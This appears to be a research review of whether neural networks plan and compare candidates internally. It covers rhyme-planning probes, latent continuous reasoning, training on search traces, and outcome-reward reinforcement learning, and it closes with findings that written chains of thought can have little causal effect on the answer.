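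In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether information about the rhyme moves to the line break, as it seems to in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

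Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. In one example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the second run into the first at one position and counted how often the model's new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of copying activations at every layer, averaged over five pairs of prompts.

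| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word of the first line | New rhyme after copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time, the rate at the line break peaked at 63%, with a margin of error from 48% to 78%. The effect of the first line's last word fell sharply around layer 30, as the effect of the line break rose. Five attention heads carried most of the information from that word to the line break. The other models depended on the last word throughout, although a probe could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest of them. Someone using only probes would have concluded that all three of the largest models plan at the line break.

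The other models may still plan even though they showed no effect at the line break, since a model could attend to "fright" early in the second line and choose the line's ending then. But the result fits Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3, in which the model picks up the rhyme near the end of the line. Maar and colleagues found a clear effect at the line break in one other model, Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

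Most of these experiments change a sound that many words share. A model that has stored the sound of "fright" has narrowed its options to "night", "light" and so on, but it may not represent any of those words yet. Neither the patching nor the steering shows that a model with public weights holds two particular endings at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

### Correct paths that a model doesn't write

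Graphs make it easier to look for unused candidates, because researchers can list every correct answer in advance. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write a path from a start node to a goal. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, no two of which shared a node other than an endpoint. Short paths had four nodes and long ones six, including the start and goal. When a network wrote one correct path, the researchers checked whether its earlier activations also contained information about the other.

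They measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *a* and *b* are the possible values of two quantities, A and B, it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If A and B each take two values equally often and always match, the result is one bit, using logarithms to base 2. If they are independent, it is zero.

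Raw activations contain too many numbers for this calculation, so the researchers trained another network to sort them into a limited set of codes, and did the same for the paths. They then calculated the mutual information between the activations and the unused correct path, and divided it by the mutual information between the activations and the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

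On short paths, the ratio was 7.60 for networks trained to predict one node at a time and 6.29 for networks trained to predict several. On long paths, the ratios were 1.45 and 1.82, respectively. The networks trained to predict several nodes also found the whole path in 85% of cases on the long task, compared with 60% for the networks trained to predict one.

The networks therefore keep some information about a correct answer that they don't give. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they didn't change the stored information to see whether the answer changed. Tracing back from the goal could explain the result, because a network that follows every edge backwards from the goal will reach both correct paths but never the decoy. On short paths, the activations contained more information about the second node after the start than about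 the first, which also suggests that the network works backwards.

Comparing the two correct paths would not help a network with this task, because they are equally long and either is an acceptable answer. Comparison would help if the edges had different weights, as in the harder version of the three-arm puzzle.

### Reasoning without choosing words

A model that writes out its reasoning has to choose a word at every step. Suppose it is working through the three-arm puzzle and assigns probabilities of 0.4 to A, 0.35 to B and 0.25 to C for the next node to consider. Once it writes A, the next pass receives A as its newest input. The text doesn't show that B was nearly as likely, though the earlier activations may still contain B.

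Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this choice. Their method, Coconut, feeds the activations of the model's last layer back in as the next input, which they call a continuous thought. They report that one continuous thought can encode several possible next steps, which lets the model explore them in parallel instead of committing to one.

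Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that this is possible for a simple problem, deciding which of two named nodes can be reached from the start. In the three-arm puzzle, with the edges pointing outwards from S, each node can be given its own vector, a list of numbers, with length 1 and at right angles to all the others. After one step, the thought is the sum of the vectors for S, A, B and C, each multiplied by ½ so that the total has length 1. After two steps, it also includes D, E and F, and the multiplier is 1/√7, or about 0.38. To check whether S leads to E, the model takes the dot product of the thought and E's vector. The result is about 0.38, whereas it would be 0 for any node the search hasn't reached.

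Zhu and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can do this in *D* steps, where *D* is the longest distance between any two nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

A thought of this kind, called a superposition, is a sum that represents several branches at once, but it doesn't record which branch each node belongs to. It can show that S leads to E, but not that the path to E starts with B. At the end, the model compares the two named nodes by checking whether the search reached them. The model never compares the branches, and it would need to store more than this sum to choose a first step.

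In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, such states appeared in networks whose training targets covered only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer transformer. As training continues, how strongly the model follows edges from its current nodes stays bounded, which lets it keep several branches open when the right one is uncertain.

### Whether trained models keep several branches

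Later tests suggest that superposition depends heavily on how a model was trained. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared three types of model. The first was an ordinary language model using Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training. At each step, it feeds the model an average of all words' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the vector for a single chosen word.

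The mixtures made almost no difference. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced a mixture with its most likely word, the activations of a 32-billion-weight model had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. One reason is that the model usually gave almost all the probability to one word, so there was little to mix. When it spread the probability over several words, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions rather than different ways to solve a problem. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites a separate analysis in which the most likely word dominated what the model did next.

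For the second test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues took models already trained to predict text and trained them further with Coconut. Each problem listed made-up facts, such as "Every dax is a wug", and the model had to choose which of two categories something belonged to. GPT-2 answered 99.0% of the problems correctly with its continuous thoughts, and the same percentage after the researchers removed them. Across four models, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the first thought, so the models seem to have found the answer in one pass and then copied it from thought to thought. The experiment doesn't show how they found it.

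The third type, small networks trained from scratch with continuous thoughts, behaved as Zhu and colleagues would predict. The thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node but kept substantial weight on its neighbours. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. This shows that the network relies on its thoughts, but the drop is large partly because of how the network was trained. It learned to name the node one step along the path after one thought, two steps along after two, and so on, so it had never learned to name the end of the path without any thoughts.

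Wide layers mattered more than many layers. At about 15 million weights each, networks with two wide layers scored 96.0% with their thoughts and 30.9% without them. Networks with twelve narrow layers scored 72.4% and 70.0%, so the thoughts made little difference. This fits Zhu and colleagues' construction, in which a thought needs enough dimensions to keep many nodes' vectors distinct.

None of this is strictly answer-only training. The networks trained from scratch had every node on the correct path as a target, and the original version of Coconut starts from written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with continuous thoughts. The networks did learn to keep weight on the other branches without a target for doing so.

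Some researchers now try to train for superposition directly. In *MUX* (2026), the training target for each continuous thought is a weighted mixture of several words from a written solution. *MUX* argues that parallel search can arise this way even though each written solution follows a single line of reasoning, and it reports better results than other methods on two search benchmarks. Those scores don't show whether a model compares the branches with each other.

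*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a model compares candidates. It tracks the probability a model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question while the model reasons without writing. The probability is first spread over several options, then one becomes the most likely. In 32% of cases, the model later switches to a different option. The option it abandons is usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and the paper reports that switching improves accuracy by 34%.

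The experiment also changed the rejected answers. When the wrong options had nothing to do with the question, the model settled on an answer much faster, and its period of exploration was 54% shorter. When none of the options was right, it never settled. The other options therefore affect how the model reaches its answer, as expected if it compares them. But a model could also score each option separately and gradually improve those scores, without working out what would follow from any of them. A strong competing option would still delay its decision, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, as in the chess network. The question also supplied the options, so the model didn't have to come up with its own.

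## Training on the search as well as the answer

Training data that contains only the best answers omits the rejected candidates, so a network has to learn without examples which candidates to consider, what order to try them in, and what is wrong with the ones it rejects. Developers can supply this information by running a search program, recording its steps as text, and training a language model to write out the whole record, called a search trace.

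### What a trace adds

In one number puzzle, the player must make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 9 by arithmetic, using each number once. The table shows a search trace beside the bare solution.

| Search trace | Solution alone |
|---|---|
| Try 9 − 5 = 4, leaving 2, 3 and 4 | 9 − 5 = 4, leaving 2, 3 and 4 |
| Try 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 4 and 5 | |
| Try 4 × 5 = 20, the most that 4 and 5 can make: dead end | |
| Go back to 2, 3 and 4 | |
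| Try 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 4 and 6 | 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 4 and 6 |
| Try 4 × 6 = 24: target reached | 4 × 6 = 24 |

The trace includes the candidate step of adding 2 and 3, what it led to, and the return to an earlier position, all of which the solution omits. A model trained on traces can therefore learn to recover from a bad step, whereas solutions contain no bad steps to learn from. Training on solutions is still answer-only training, because the three operations are the puzzle's answer. But the model doesn't have to find them all in one pass, since once it has written 9 − 5 = 4, later passes can use the 4.

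A full trace shows the order in which a search tried its steps, but it can omit the rule that produced that order. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes such a trace for making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search program starts with 2 × 5, which gives 10 but leaves the 3 unused, and both of its next steps miss the target. It goes back and tries 2 × 3, which also fails twice, then goes back again and finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) deliberately left such rules out of their traces because they thought a model that had to infer the rules could later improve them through training.

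### Streams of search

Gandhi and colleagues compare their work with two related projects. In 2022, Yang and colleagues introduced procedure cloning, training transformers to reproduce the steps of searches such as Monte Carlo tree search. In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues trained a transformer on traces of A*, including the value A* gives each state to guide its search. Both groups aimed to imitate one fixed search method, though Lehnert and colleagues also wanted to make it more efficient.

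Gandhi and colleagues instead mixed traces from twelve search programs, to see whether a model would learn different strategies and perhaps find new ones. Their problems came from Countdown, a version of the number puzzle with four starting numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They trained two language models from scratch, each with 250 million weights, on the same 500,000 problems and for the same number of steps. One model trained on search traces, only 57% of which reached the target, and the other trained on a correct solution to every problem.

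On new sets of numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.27% of the problems and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73%, even though the traces contained only about 285,000 correct solutions. The search programs did slightly better on average than the trace model, but they could calculate the result of each operation exactly. The model had to predict these results, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace. It also didn't simply copy one program, since its overlap with the most similar one was 0.57 on a scale where 1 means that two searches visit exactly the same states.

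Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts. In one method, the model wrote new traces for the training problems. The researchers kept 100,000 that reached the target, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points after three rounds. A reinforcement-learning method that rewarded correct and short traces raised accuracy by about six points.

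The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems whose original traces had failed, though a different program might have solved many of those problems. They solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the programs could solve, which is better evidence that they had surpassed the programs they learned from.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way to combine solutions with searches. The researchers give a trained model the first few steps of a correct solution as a hint, let it search for the rest itself, and use the successful traces for further training. The hint leaves less to search, so the model succeeds more often.

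### One long search or many short attempts

A search trace is much longer than a solution, so a model that writes out the trace uses far more computation on each problem. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) asked whether that computation would be better used for many short attempts.

The experiments used Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles, in which only about 20 of the 81 cells start filled. A depth-first search, which follows one path at a time, produced traces for each game. For each game, one model learned from the full traces and another from only the correct solutions in those traces. The Countdown models had 17 million weights and the Sudoku models 38 million. In the tests, the trace model wrote one long search, while the solution model used the same total computation to write several different solutions. The solution model got credit for a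 problem if any of its attempts was right.

The solution model did better than the trace model on Countdown at every level of computation, but the trace model did better on Sudoku. The Countdown result needn't conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding, since they compared one trace with one solution. The result suggests that much of the benefit of a trace in Countdown comes from having more than one try.

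Giving credit for any correct attempt assumes there is a way to recognise one, which is easy in Countdown because a short program can check the arithmetic. When Qin and colleagues instead took the solution that the model wrote most often, accuracy was close to that of a single attempt, partly because a puzzle can have several correct solutions that split the vote. The winning method on Countdown is therefore a search in which the model proposes candidates, a checker evaluates them, and a programmed rule keeps one that works. The model doesn't make the comparison, just as the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues only supplied scores for a program to compare.

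The trace model also had the weaknesses of the depth-first program it learned from. That program solved only 57% of its Countdown problems, and the model tended to make many mistakes on problems where the program had made many. Of the problems the solution model could solve, it solved most in fewer than ten attempts. Qin and colleagues tested models with 3 to 144 million weights and found that larger solution models did better on Countdown, while larger trace models did not. Larger trace models did improve on Sudoku, where the program solved about 97% of the boards.

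Writing out every step can waste computation too. Qin and colleagues shortened the Countdown traces by leaving out the last step of each line of search, so the model had to work out that step without writing it. The new model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and did about as well as the solution model. Only two numbers are left at the last step, so there are few possible results to check, and the network could apparently do that step internally. The experiment doesn't show whether it checked all the results or recognised pairs that work.

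Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the games mainly to depth. A Countdown solution has three steps, while a hard Sudoku board has 50 to 60 empty cells. A model that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time would get three in a row right about 73% of the time, but 55 in a row only about 0.3% of the time. A search can go back to the point just before an error and keep the earlier correct choices, which a fresh attempt would discard.

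To test this explanation, the researchers joined two Countdown puzzles into one, so that a model had to solve both in turn. The solution model's lead over the trace model shrank, and in some cases the trace model did better. They also filled in ten more cells on each Sudoku board, which reduced the trace model's lead among models with 38 million weights. The results for smaller models were unclear.

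Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers affected the two Countdown models differently. The trace model's accuracy rose to nearly 70%, well above that of the depth-first program whose traces it had learned from, and its searches became less like the program's. The solution model solved 82 of the 200 test puzzles on its first attempt, but the earlier version had solved all 82 within 64 attempts. Training therefore helped the model solve on its first attempt puzzles it could already solve with repeated attempts, but it also made the attempts so similar that making more of them helped little.

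### Why an inefficient search can be a better lesson

In Countdown, any route to the target is acceptable, so a search can stop at its first success. Finding the lowest-cost path through a graph requires comparing the totals of different paths, as in the three-arm puzzle with edge costs. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) reports training small transformers on this task, using graphs with up to seven layers of nodes and up to six nodes in each inner layer.

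Each step in their traces gives a partial path and its cost so far. For the arms through B and C in the three-arm puzzle, a trace that works layer by layer could be

S B 3; S C 1; S B E 4; S C E 6

and a depth-first trace could be

S C 1; S C E 6; S B 3; S B E 4

Both traces contain the totals 4 and 6, which are all a model needs to choose B. On larger graphs, working layer by layer is more efficient because the search finds the lowest total for reaching every node in one layer before it moves to the next. A depth-first search often extends a path and later finds a lower total for one of its nodes, so it has to recalculate the totals that follow. Depth-first traces averaged 58 steps, compared with 33 for layer-by-layer traces.

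The researchers first trained a 28.5-million-parameter model on about 340,000 graphs and their cheapest paths, without traces. It did not learn a method that worked on new large graphs, but the same kind of model trained with efficient traces did. Answer-only training therefore failed on a task that requires comparing candidates. However, the model had only three layers, which may be too few to compare all the paths before it writes the first node of its answer.

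Training on the inefficient traces worked better than training on the efficient ones. When each model trained on 128 million tokens, or pieces of text, the depth-first model was the most accurate, even though its traces were longer and so covered about a third fewer graphs. Length alone doesn't explain this. Writing every step of the efficient traces twice raised the average to 65 steps but slightly lowered accuracy. A third method, which explored paths in random order, averaged 43 steps and did worst.

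Alberghi and colleagues think depth-first traces help because they are easier to predict. Each step usually adds one node to the path just before it, whereas a layer-by-layer search jumps between paths of equal length in no fixed order. The depth-first model was more confident about each piece of text it wrote, though this correlation doesn't prove the explanation. Both methods came close to perfect accuracy with enough data, so the advantage is in how quickly a model learns.

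These results seem to conflict with those of Qin and colleagues, who found that copying an inefficient search hurt their Countdown model's performance. The results may differ because every trace in the shortest-path study contained the best path, so copying a long search only takes more time. Many of the Countdown traces never reached the target, so a model that copied them closely also learned to produce failed searches.

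### Whether the answer depends on the written comparison

A model could write a convincing search without using it. It might work out the answer in its first few forward passes and then write dead ends because its training examples contained them. The trace would not be deliberation, because the rejected candidates would have no effect on the answer.

Gandhi and colleagues' results make this unlikely for many of their problems. A model of the same size, trained to write the solution directly, solved only about a quarter of the problems, so the trace model probably didn't have the answer to most of the others before it began. But this doesn't show that each failure guided the next attempt, since a model that tried different attempts at random until one worked would also benefit from a long trace.

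The shortest-path traces allow a better test because the answer should depend on the totals. In the three-arm puzzle, a researcher could change the text from "S C E 6" to "S C E 3" and see whether the model now chooses C. This is the same test as changing a stored total in a network's activations, but it is much easier because the total is in plain text.

Alberghi and colleagues report indirect evidence instead. Early in the second pass through the training data, the depth-first model often improved suddenly. The share of steps whose cost matched their path rose from 33% to 97%, repeated steps fell from 20% to 3%, and the model began to do better on new graphs. We would expect this if the answer depended on correct totals, but a general improvement in the model could also have caused all three changes.

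Writing more text can help a model for reasons unrelated to search, because it gives the model extra passes and extra training targets. Repeated steps didn't help, which suggests that extra passes alone weren't responsible here. Yet Alberghi and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that the structure of written reasoning often matters more than its content. If a model learned equally well from traces with wrong totals, its higher accuracy could not come from copying a correct comparison. The format might instead help it organise its computation, or the extra targets might improve its internal representations. Higher accuracy after training on traces is therefore weak evidence of deliberation unless changing a trace also changes the answer.

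### Learning how to search a world model

In a written search, one network proposes each step and predicts its result, so its prediction errors become part of the search. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) separates these two tasks. It gives a game-playing agent a world model learned from the agent's own experience, and the agent learns how to use it.

Before each real move, the agent usually takes 19 imagined steps. At each step it picks an action, and the world model predicts the next state and the reward. The agent also decides whether to continue from the imagined state or go back to the real one, and it must go back once it is five steps deep. For each possible move, a program records how often the agent has tried it and the average and highest predicted returns. A return combines the predicted rewards with an estimate of later rewards. The agent receives this summary and makes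 a real move after the last imagined step.

Thinker gives the agent the means to search without showing it how. In the basic design, only real moves earn rewards, and the agent learns from those rewards alone which steps to imagine. Chung and colleagues also tried a bonus for imagining better outcomes, but the agent learned to plan just as well without it.

After 50 million frames of play, the Thinker agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the imagined steps. Guez and colleagues' recurrent network, which has no separate world model, had reached about 93% after the same amount of play. That network's design suits Sokoban particularly well, whereas Thinker also improved scores on many Atari games.

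The agent's searches are easy to follow because the world model can render each imagined state as an image. In one Sokoban level, the agent imagined four sequences of moves that pushed different boxes towards targets. Its next five real moves followed the third sequence, which had a high predicted return.

Monte Carlo tree search goes back to the current position after each new state it evaluates. The agent instead tended to continue along a promising line and go back when it imagined something bad, such as getting a box permanently stuck, so it explored a few lines deeply. Tree search usually picks the move it has visited most often. The agent's real moves also reflected the number of visits, but they followed the highest predicted return more closely. With the same world model, tree search needed 1,280 simulations per move to solve as many levels as the agent did with 19 imagined steps.

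The evidence of deliberation is stronger for this agent than for networks whose candidates researchers have to decode from activations. The agent generates several sequences of moves, the world model predicts their results, and the sequences can be compared by predicted return. When Chung and colleagues replaced the imagined actions with random ones, performance fell sharply, so what the agent imagined mattered for its real moves. They didn't test the comparison more directly by changing the predicted return of a rejected sequence to see whether the agent would then choose it.

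The program that summarises the returns does part of the comparison for the agent, but the agent can learn to plan without it. When the researchers removed the summaries, an agent with memory learned more slowly but finished only slightly worse. An agent with neither summaries nor memory didn't learn to plan, because it couldn't recall the sequences it had already imagined. Even an agent with memory failed when the researchers also removed the value estimates and suggested moves that came with the world model. Chung and colleagues think judging an unfinished sequence from its predicted state alone was probably too difficult for the agent to learn.

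## Rewarding only the final answer while the model may reason in writing

Instead of supplying search traces, developers can let the model write any text before its answer, check only the answer, and train the model to make texts that ended in a correct answer more likely. This is still answer-only training, because the reward doesn't depend on the steps the model writes. But those steps come before the answer and can change it, so rewarding correct answers can indirectly favour useful steps.

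### How a reward for the answer reaches the steps

In the three-arm puzzle with edge costs, the path through B costs 4 and the path through C costs 6. Suppose a language model samples four chains of thought for this puzzle.

| Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B then E costs 3 + 1 = 4, and C then E costs 1 + 5 = 6 | B | 1 | +1 |
| E joins B, and B joins S | B | 1 | +1 |
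| S–C is cheap, and C leads to E | C | 0 | −1 |
| B then E costs 3 + 1 = 4, and C then E costs 1 + 1 = 2 | C | 0 | −1 |

The advantage compares each sample with the rest of its group. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, it equals the sample's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The training program then changes the weights to make every word of the first two samples more likely and every word of the last two less likely.

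The second sample earns as much credit as the first, although it doesn't compare the paths. The fourth loses credit for its one wrong sum and for the sensible decision to add up both paths. Some of this unfairness averages out over many puzzles with different costs, because a model that stops at the first node it finds next to E will often be wrong, while one that adds up both paths correctly will always be right.

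Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the model's chance of giving the right answer y to a problem x as a sum over every chain z that it might write. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes the chain, and the second is the chance that the right answer follows it. Suppose the model compares both paths 30% of the time and traces back from E the rest of the time. It is right 95% of the time when it compares and 50% of the time when it traces back. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.635. If training raises the share of comparisons to 80%, the expected reward rises to 0.86. But if the model is right 95% of the time whichever chain it writes, comparing more often does not raise the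 expected reward.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first prominent open model to learn this way without first imitating written reasoning. During training, its own written reasoning grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, but it was hard to read. Sullivan and Koller say that the model switched between English and Chinese, and that a penalty for switching made the text clearer but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller also credit larger-scale training of this kind with recent models' ability to complete long programming tasks and solve long-standing mathematical problems.

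### Rare successes and new abilities

If all four samples in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. Training therefore depends on the model already succeeding occasionally. This has led researchers to dispute whether outcome rewards teach a model to solve new problems or only make its occasional successes more frequent.

Researchers usually approach this by comparing the trained model with its base model, the version from which the training started. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate

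pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct answers in 16 samples, the estimated pass@8 is 77%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time. If the trained model solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four, pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 60%.

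Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). As Yang explains in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the base models overtook the trained ones once each model had hundreds of samples per problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 samples, only 0–1% of the problems could be solved by the trained model but not the base model. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training added no reasoning that the base model couldn't already produce.

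A correct answer among a thousand samples can be weak evidence of ability, though. One of those sets came from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would give the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Researchers therefore need to read the successful samples or rely on smaller values of k.

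In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school arithmetic problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next word, and right afterwards. They then sampled the untrained model up to 64 times on each problem. It was right on 23.5% of single attempts (pass@1), solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts (pass@8), and solved all 29 within 64. Lucky guessing can't explain much of this, since almost a quarter of single attempts were right.

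In a related model, much of the early gain had little to do with reasoning. Du and colleagues used a strict score, which required the format used in training, and a lenient score, which accepted any correct answer. A short period of training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less. They got a similar effect in the untrained model by adding a few internal features associated with formatting and the layout of steps. Another 2,000 training steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the answers themselves.

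### Habits that training can strengthen

Training can make a model deliberate far more often without giving it a new ability. For example, a model might compare candidates in 5% of its chains of thought before training and in 90% afterwards.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied such habits in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, with the same outcome rewards on the Countdown number puzzle. The Qwen model improved much more. Before any training, it already tended to check its results and go back after a failed attempt, while the Llama model seldom did either. When they first trained the Llama model on examples of these habits, it then improved about as much as the Qwen model under the same rewards, even if the examples reached wrong answers.

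The reward thus seems to strengthen checking and backtracking in models that already do some of both. It may fail to produce them where they are very rare, for the same reason that a model learns nothing from a puzzle it never solves. Checking and backtracking are parts of a search, but a model can check its arithmetic or abandon a failed attempt without comparing two candidates.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find out which choices produce the gain, they had the untrained model write the solutions and compared the two models' most likely next tokens at each position. They inserted the trained model's choice only where these differed.

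The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the full gain. Part of this gain came from the first word, since the trained model nearly always opened with "Alright" and forcing the untrained model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Later choices mattered more. Accuracy reached only 14.7% when the researchers kept "Alright" but used the untrained model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed.

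The trained model chose about 4 per cent of the tokens, or about 250 in each solution, since the solutions averaged 6,217 tokens. Each choice affected the text that followed, and the solutions were almost twice as long as the untrained model's own. The experiment shows that the untrained model can carry out most of a solution when the trained model makes these choices, but not that it could reliably make them itself.

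Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training simply makes the model favour texts it was already likely to produce. A sampling method that favours such texts without any training gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems under the same length limit. On an easier set, it raised pass@1 by two to four percentage points, though the 4-billion-weight model solved slightly fewer of the problems when given eight attempts at each. A general preference for likely texts therefore explains little of the improvement on hard problems.

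### A stricter test of new ability

Pass@1 also depends on how much a model may write. A model that runs out of space before answering scores zero, even if it was close to a solution. Yang compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from and split each change in pass@1 into three parts:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the gain from answering within the limit more often, and reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model finishes. Reach is Yang's test of new ability. A model counts as failing a problem only if it finishes eight attempts and gets all eight wrong. Reach is the sum of the trained model's success rates on problems the base model fails, minus the sum of the base model's success rates on problems the trained model fails, with the difference divided by the number of problems.

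Suppose there are 100 problems. The trained model is right half the time on each of two problems that the base model left unsolved, and the base model is right a quarter of the time on one problem that the trained model left unsolved. Reach is then (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25) / 100, or 0.75 percentage points. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so without the subtraction, bad luck for the base model would look like new ability in the trained model.

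With each model limited to the length used in its training, pass@1 on physics problems rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Finishing accounted for 1.7 points, reliability for 2.6 and reach for 0.3. Across four sets of physics and mathematics problems, reach accounted for at most 2.1 points for any model.

Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The base model got further attempts at 121 of them and solved 87 within 56 more tries. In another 22, the trained model was no longer the only one to succeed when both models tried again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. That left 3 problems that only the trained model had solved. Yang read the remaining 23 cases without drawing more samples and found 2 more, for a total of 5.

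In a separate comparison, a language model looked for the step that made the trained model's solution right and the base model's wrong. All 26 steps it found also appeared in the base model's other attempts. In 17 cases, the base model had written the step in a wrong solution but had not carried it through. This suggests that training helped the models carry through useful steps they could already produce.

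In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues claimed that prolonged reinforcement learning does produce new abilities, reporting that it let a model solve problems its base model could not. A later version, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps and was among Yang's 20 models. It accounted for two of the five wins that held up. Its reach was small by Yang's definition, but that definition excludes any problem on which the base model failed to finish even one of its eight attempts. If the excluded problems that the base model never got right counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points.

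Yang's test is stricter than comparing pass@1 and more practical than comparing pass@1024. But all of the base models could already write long chains of thought, which they had learned partly from stronger models, so outcome rewards may have had less to add. Eighteen of the 20 base models had at most 7 billion weights, and neither Yang nor Du and colleagues tested the much larger systems that have solved open mathematical problems.

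Sullivan and Koller found signs of new behaviour in models that had very low accuracy before training. A small Llama model correctly answered about 8% of school arithmetic problems before training and 23% afterwards. They call this new behaviour because the model couldn't have improved so much just by learning to stop after its first answer. However, they measured accuracy on single attempts, so training might only have made the model more likely to give correct answers that it previously gave rarely.

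The evidence therefore favours the view that this training makes small and medium-sized models more likely to produce reasoning they were already capable of, rather than giving them new abilities. Longer training may be an exception. The evidence does not settle whether the written reasoning helps the model reach its answer.

### When writing the steps makes no difference

A chain of thought can contain a perfect comparison that has no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting chains short. They stopped a model after each token of its chain, made it answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer that it had originally given. Their measure of causal importance is

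CIR = (1 / T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the answer's probability after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole chain. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives B a probability of 0.9 from the first word to the last, its CIR is zero, whatever it writes in between.

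Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency, or whether a chain gives a reader enough to reach an answer. They removed the answer from each chain and gave the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without it. The chain counted as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times. This standard is lenient, because a chain can leave out steps and still indicate an answer.

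They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, using outcome rewards. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, the answer hardly depended on the chain for 18 of the 40. On one task, rotating and cropping tables of numbers, accuracy rose while the chains shrank to vague plans without intermediate tables.

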